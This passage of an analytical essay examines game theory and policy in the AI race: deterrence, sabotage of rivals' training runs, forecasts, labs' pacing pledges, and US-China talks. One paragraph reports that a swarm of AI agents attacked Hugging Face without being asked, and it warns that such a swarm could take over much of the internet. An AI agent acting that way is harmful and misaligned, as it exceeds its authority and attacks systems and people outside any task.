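For states, nuclear weapons are an obstacle to the last step. Even a superintelligence would need extraordinary reliability to take away a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leader has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, three would still get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be about 5 percent. To have an even chance of stopping them all, the leader would need about a 99.8 percent chance of stopping each one.

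This calculation treats each interception as independent, which favors the view that nuclear deterrence would survive an AI lead. An attack on the rival's command system might disable every warhead at once, or none. But the leading state would have to rely on such an attack without having tried it, and could lose several cities if it failed.

Nuclear weapons are a poor punishment for merely developing AI faster. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over a rival's companies taking over the world's software markets. Nuclear weapons limit how far the leader in AI can push a nuclear-armed rival, which makes a lead less valuable, but a lead could still be decisive economically. They also don't protect countries that lack them, or a company that has fallen behind a competitor.

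### Sabotage

A state that expects to lose its power to punish could act before a rival's lead becomes decisive. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The possible measures range from spying and covert tampering with a training run to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centers.

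If the threat worked, it would restore the punishment that a decisive lead removes. The largest AI data centers now approach a gigawatt of power capacity, enough for roughly a million American homes by Epoch AI's estimate, so they are hard to hide or move.

Critics doubted the nuclear analogy soon after the proposal appeared, including Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. A missile launch is obvious, but a bid for AI dominance has no clear starting point. A rival may not know how close a project is to success, especially if the advance comes from a better algorithm rather than a larger data center. Sabotage might only delay the project, or it might start a war.

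The delay an attack causes matters for the same reason as the lead. If a rival is seven months behind and each successful attack sets the leader back three months, the rival needs three attacks to catch up, and the leader will defend itself better after the first. OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests how an attack on a single project might cause less delay than planned. In the week after the new restrictions on Astra, the computing power devoted to that class of models fell by 59 percent, but researchers moved other work onto the idle chips and made up about 85 percent of the drop. If a saboteur ruined one training run, the developer might soon use the chips for another. Destroying the chips would do more lasting harm but be much harder to deny.

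Sabotage also has to be conditional to support cooperation. A state that attacks whoever is in front, whether or not the leader has broken an agreement, gives the leader no reason to hold back. It behaves like the players in Root's model, who sabotage each other in equilibrium. For the threat of sabotage to work like a trigger strategy, both sides must be able to recognize the limit and see whether either has crossed it.

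### What forecasters expect

Most published forecasts concern the second step, and they have changed quickly. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that if AI automated its own research, there was a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years would. If ten years of progress happened in one year, a seven-month lag would amount to the six-year gap in the example above.

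Forecasts also differ about when such a loop would begin. Soon after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. In November 2026, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. In October, Owen and Bye had described AI as still far from automating AI research. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028.

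Some people changed their views much more than others in response to the same evidence. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz himself found METR's estimate of about 2 unsurprising, and thought simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its successors without human help, less than a year away.

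None of these is a forecast that a lead would be decisive. Someone could expect full automation in 2027 and still think that three companies will achieve it within a few months of one another, or that nuclear weapons will keep any of them from ruling the world. To estimate the chance of a decisive lead, a forecaster has to multiply the probabilities of the four steps, each conditional on the ones before it. If each probability is 50 percent, the result is about 6 percent. At 70 percent each it is 24 percent, and at 80 percent it is 41 percent.

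Those differences would change the results in the common matrix. When p is 0.9 and the leader gets 3 a round, cooperation is risk-dominant at 24 percent but not at 41 percent. If the leader gets 10 a round, cooperation is an equilibrium at 6 percent but impossible at 24 percent. The relevant probability in the matrix is the chance that accelerating alone wins the lead, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody eventually gets one.

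Expert judgment can't estimate these probabilities to within ten or twenty percentage points. No earlier technology has automated its own development, so forecasters can't check their forecasts against similar cases, and many rely on the same few data sets from the companies. Their judgments show that informed people take a decisive lead seriously and disagree widely about it. Forecasters can also identify which observations would change people's minds. For example, if a follower stayed the same number of months behind while the leader's research sped up severalfold, that would be evidence against a growing delay, though not against a growing gap in capability.

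### Acting on a belief in a decisive lead

Players choose according to what they expect, so belief in a decisive lead can destroy cooperation even if no such lead is possible. Suppose that p is 0.9 in the common matrix and that accelerating alone would never win a decisive lead. If one government wrongly believes that accelerating alone would win one half the time, it will accelerate whatever it expects its rival to do. A rival that knows the truth would prefer mutual restraint, but if it is certain that the other government will accelerate, its best reply is to accelerate too. That remains its best reply even if it is only 90 percent sure that the other government holds the false belief.

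The belief that an AI lead would be decisive can affect both governments' choices even if neither holds it. It is enough for each to suspect that the other holds it, or that the other suspects them of holding it. Private doubts help only if each side can convince the other that they are real, and a government will persuade few people that a lead would be worthless while it spends heavily to get one.

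A mistaken belief of this kind is hard to correct. If both sides accelerate, neither gets far ahead, so they never learn what would have happened if one had raced alone. The American nuclear monopoly was a rare chance to check such a belief against events. Two governments may also make the opposite mistake, wrongly dismissing the idea of a decisive lead and cooperating until one of them discovers that it can win.

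In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage. Mueller was also one of the RAND critics of MAIM. Instead of sabotage, they propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever gets to AGI first. A state that could ride out a rival's breakthrough would still be able to respond, so the rival would have less to gain from racing alone. The state would also have less reason to panic if it learned that the rival was ahead. The benefit depends partly on visibility, because a rival that can't see the preparations may still believe that a breakthrough would be decisive.

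## What AI developers and governments have said and done

Since January 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies have said publicly that they would prefer a slower race. They may face an assurance problem, in which each company would slow down if it were convinced that the others would too. But their statements don't establish this, because players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma could say the same things and then accelerate.

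Most evidence fits both games, because in both, each player prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race but will race if it expects the others to. If a player is sure that the others are holding back, it will accelerate in a prisoner's dilemma. In the other game it will hold back, because accelerating would bring a large enough shared loss. The most informative case would therefore be a company that knew its rivals had slowed and could speed up without their noticing. It would speed up if only the threat of retaliation had restrained it, but hold back if it feared a shared catastrophe enough.

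### Conditional statements

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer this, but an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh read the exchange as a sign that each company would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do.

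The exchange fits a prisoner's dilemma equally well. Neither man said whether his company would keep to a pause that it could secretly break. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests he expected somebody to be tempted to cheat. If the companies needed only assurance, reliable information about one another's plans would be enough to sustain a pause.

Employees of frontier AI companies issued a public statement in July 2026. By late September, according to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the US government in an open letter to support international work on the tools needed to pace AI. Employees don't set their company's speed, but a company that promised to slow down would find it harder to cheat if it had to deceive its own staff.

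On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Both reasons concern shared danger rather than retaliation by rivals, so they would still apply if one company could win a decisive lead.

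Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Only the first step is unconditional, since Anthropic promised to take it regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei also said that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting evaluators confirm that they are, not halting training. Without a more exact definition of "enough time", rivals could disagree about whether anyone had defected.

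The other chief executives responded quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised evaluators the same kind of access, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI also backed the call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), and Hassabis soon joined them. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

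### How much the statements prove

The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) pointed out the next day that it was unclear how far the companies would go in limiting themselves. A company that intends to race gains if its rivals hold back, so it has a reason to encourage them to do so. This is true even in an assurance problem. If acceleration brings a shared loss of 1.5 in the common matrix, a player who has decided to accelerate gets 1.5 if the other holds back and −0.5 if both accelerate. A promise of restraint is therefore weak evidence that a company intends to keep it, although messages helped players reach the better equilibrium in Charness's stag hunt experiment.

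An action can be much stronger evidence than an endorsement, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is a conditional cooperator. Every conditional cooperator would endorse pacing, but so would 90 percent of other rivals, so an endorsement raises the estimate only to 32 percent. Suppose the rival then delays a training run, which half of conditional cooperators would do but only 10 percent of others. The estimate rises to 70 percent, just above the two thirds that cooperation requires in Skyrms's game. But if 40 percent of the others would also have delayed, for reasons of their own, the estimate reaches only 37 percent.

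### The White House accord

The companies had a chance to put their support for a slower pace in writing on 29 September 2026, seventeen days after Amodei's call, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Newsroom America, *Media Monitor*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police.

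Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model it would not slow the race, because each company would gain as much as before from speeding up. Audits could still make the race safer by getting companies to do more safety work, but only to a limited extent. In Gan's illustrative calculation, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent if every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. A common limit on research would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

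The lack of a speed limit is some evidence that the September endorsements carried little commitment, but there are other explanations. The administration wanted companies to press ahead. Amodei had also warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Competitors that agreed to improve their products more slowly might look like a cartel, and American law is less tolerant of cartels than it was when the railways formed theirs.

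### Anthropic's delay

The clearest act of restraint came from Anthropic, which delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees away from work on advancing the frontier, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

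Neither game predicts that a company will slow down alone while it expects its rivals to race. Anthropic had argued that a pause by one lab would "change who the front-runner is" without producing wider deliberation (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The delay may have been an opening move that Anthropic hoped others would copy, or Anthropic may have considered the danger high enough to justify slowing down regardless of what its rivals did.

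The delay could also have been in Anthropic's own interest. Better security protects its lead from theft as well as protecting the public, and customers kept access to its existing models. A rival that thinks Anthropic would have delayed anyway has learned little about whether Anthropic would reciprocate.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project estimated in December 2026 that the pause would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks. Both could be right. A company might lose much of a small lead in six weeks, while the first dangerous system is barely delayed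 because smaller experiments and rivals' work continue.

No rival showed signs in the first five days of having delayed a training run in return. OpenAI joined the calls for guardrails, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Five days is too short to conclude that rivals have refused to reciprocate, and a company could postpone a run without telling anyone, though a secret delay can't reassure a rival.

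The companies have come closer to reciprocity on admitting evaluators. Altman matched Anthropic's promise on the day Amodei made it, and Anthropic has since begun working with its evaluators. Cooperation might start this way in an assurance problem. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than slowing down, so a player in a prisoner's dilemma might admit them too.

Anthropic's delay doesn't mean that it would join a full pause. In January Amodei had said he would prefer one if everyone took part, but in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and a verified global pause would remove that concern. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply if everyone paused. He added that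 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic may therefore face an assurance problem over moderate slowing and still prefer to keep developing AI even if everyone else stopped.

Anthropic's strategy is to lead the industry and make its safety practices a standard that others copy. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by racing to stay in front, Anthropic induces others to race as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, concedes that being ahead speeds up the field and that the strategy would still work to some extent if Anthropic were behind. He says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But a rival that sees only the resulting models may find it hard to tell whether Anthropic is leading reluctantly or eagerly.

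### The United States and China

A pause by American companies would also leave the problem of China. When Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the channel, which he called a hotline, and cited a White House fact sheet. A fact sheet records what one government says it has arranged, but it is weaker than a treaty. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits how fast either country develops AI.

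The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

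Even if both governments acted on all of these remarks, neither would have to slow down. Human control of weapons limits how a country uses AI, but not how fast it trains new models. The talks therefore provide little evidence of whether either government would match the other's restraint. The main result of the talks so far is the hotline, which could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack.

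### What would supply assurance

The largest data centers are hard to hide from rivals, but they look much the same from outside whether their chips are serving customers or training a new model. In Gan's model, a company that devotes half of its computing power to capabilities research reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. At a quarter, it takes about 22 months. A company that promised to use a quarter but secretly used half could therefore finish about four months ahead of rivals that kept their word, without building anything new.

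Amodei describes evaluators embedded in AI companies as the key to verifying any commitment to pacing and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. They would check whether a company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

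Evaluators can reassure a company's rivals only if they are free to report what matters and the rivals believe them. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show why this is difficult. An evaluator could instead answer a simple question, such as whether a company had exceeded a limit on computing power. That would reveal fewer secrets, but the companies would first have to agree on the limit.

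Inspection is harder between governments. An inspector who learns enough about a training run to tell whether it breaks an agreement may also learn how to copy it, and the United States and China would each suspect the other's inspectors of spying. A hotline doesn't let either government check the other's data centers.

Incident reports can bring the two sides' views of the danger closer together, though they don't show how fast a rival is moving. Agreement about the danger matters because the side that sees less of it may race whatever its rival does. The Hugging Face attack seems to have had some effect of this kind, since it was one of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind. However, companies have an incentive to play down their own failures, so reports are more convincing if somebody else can investigate.

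Companies lose less from misplaced trust when they take small steps. Suppose two companies play the common matrix in monthly rounds with a discount factor of 0.95, and either can break an agreement right after one check and go unpunished until the next. The table shows how confident each company must be that the other will reciprocate.

| Time between checks | Minimum belief |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.05 |
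| 3 months | 0.17 |
| 6 months | 0.36 |
| 12 months | 0.85 |
| 18 months | None is enough |

Companies that could not trust each other for a year might therefore agree to slow down for a month, check that everyone has complied, and continue. This assumes that no single breach between checks can win a decisive lead, which becomes less safe to assume as AI speeds up research. If research went ten times as fast, six weeks of cheating would bring more than a year of progress at the old pace, so companies would have to check each other more often as the technology advanced.

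Beyond voluntary checks, Amodei has proposed federal legislation that would include mandatory evaluators, testing and audits, and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. A company that faced only an assurance problem might not need a law to keep it to an agreement. Amodei therefore seems either to expect that some companies will be tempted to race ahead even if the others slow down, or to doubt that they can all become confident enough without a law. In either case, a law with real penalties could make restraint the better choice for every American company, but it would not bind Chinese ones.

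### Who gains from a slower race

Critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies, which have reason to favor a pause that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei himself argued that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without their losing commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead.

A leader that benefits from a freeze has less reason to break it, so its promise to pause may be more credible than one made at great sacrifice. But those behind have less reason to accept a freeze. They also need more patience to keep to unequal terms, and if the gap is large, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, they may race even if they are certain that the leader will pause.

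Anthropic's delay gave its rivals six weeks in which they could catch up, so it was not a freeze of this kind. Its proposals for China are closer to such a freeze. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. The Chinese government could see this as agreeing to slow down while it is behind and still short of chips. It might reasonably ask for easier access to chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits in return.

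The American lead also makes it easier for the United States to slow down first. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If China used a short American slowdown to catch up by a few weeks, the United States could speed up again while still ahead. China would take a greater risk by slowing first, since it could fall further behind.
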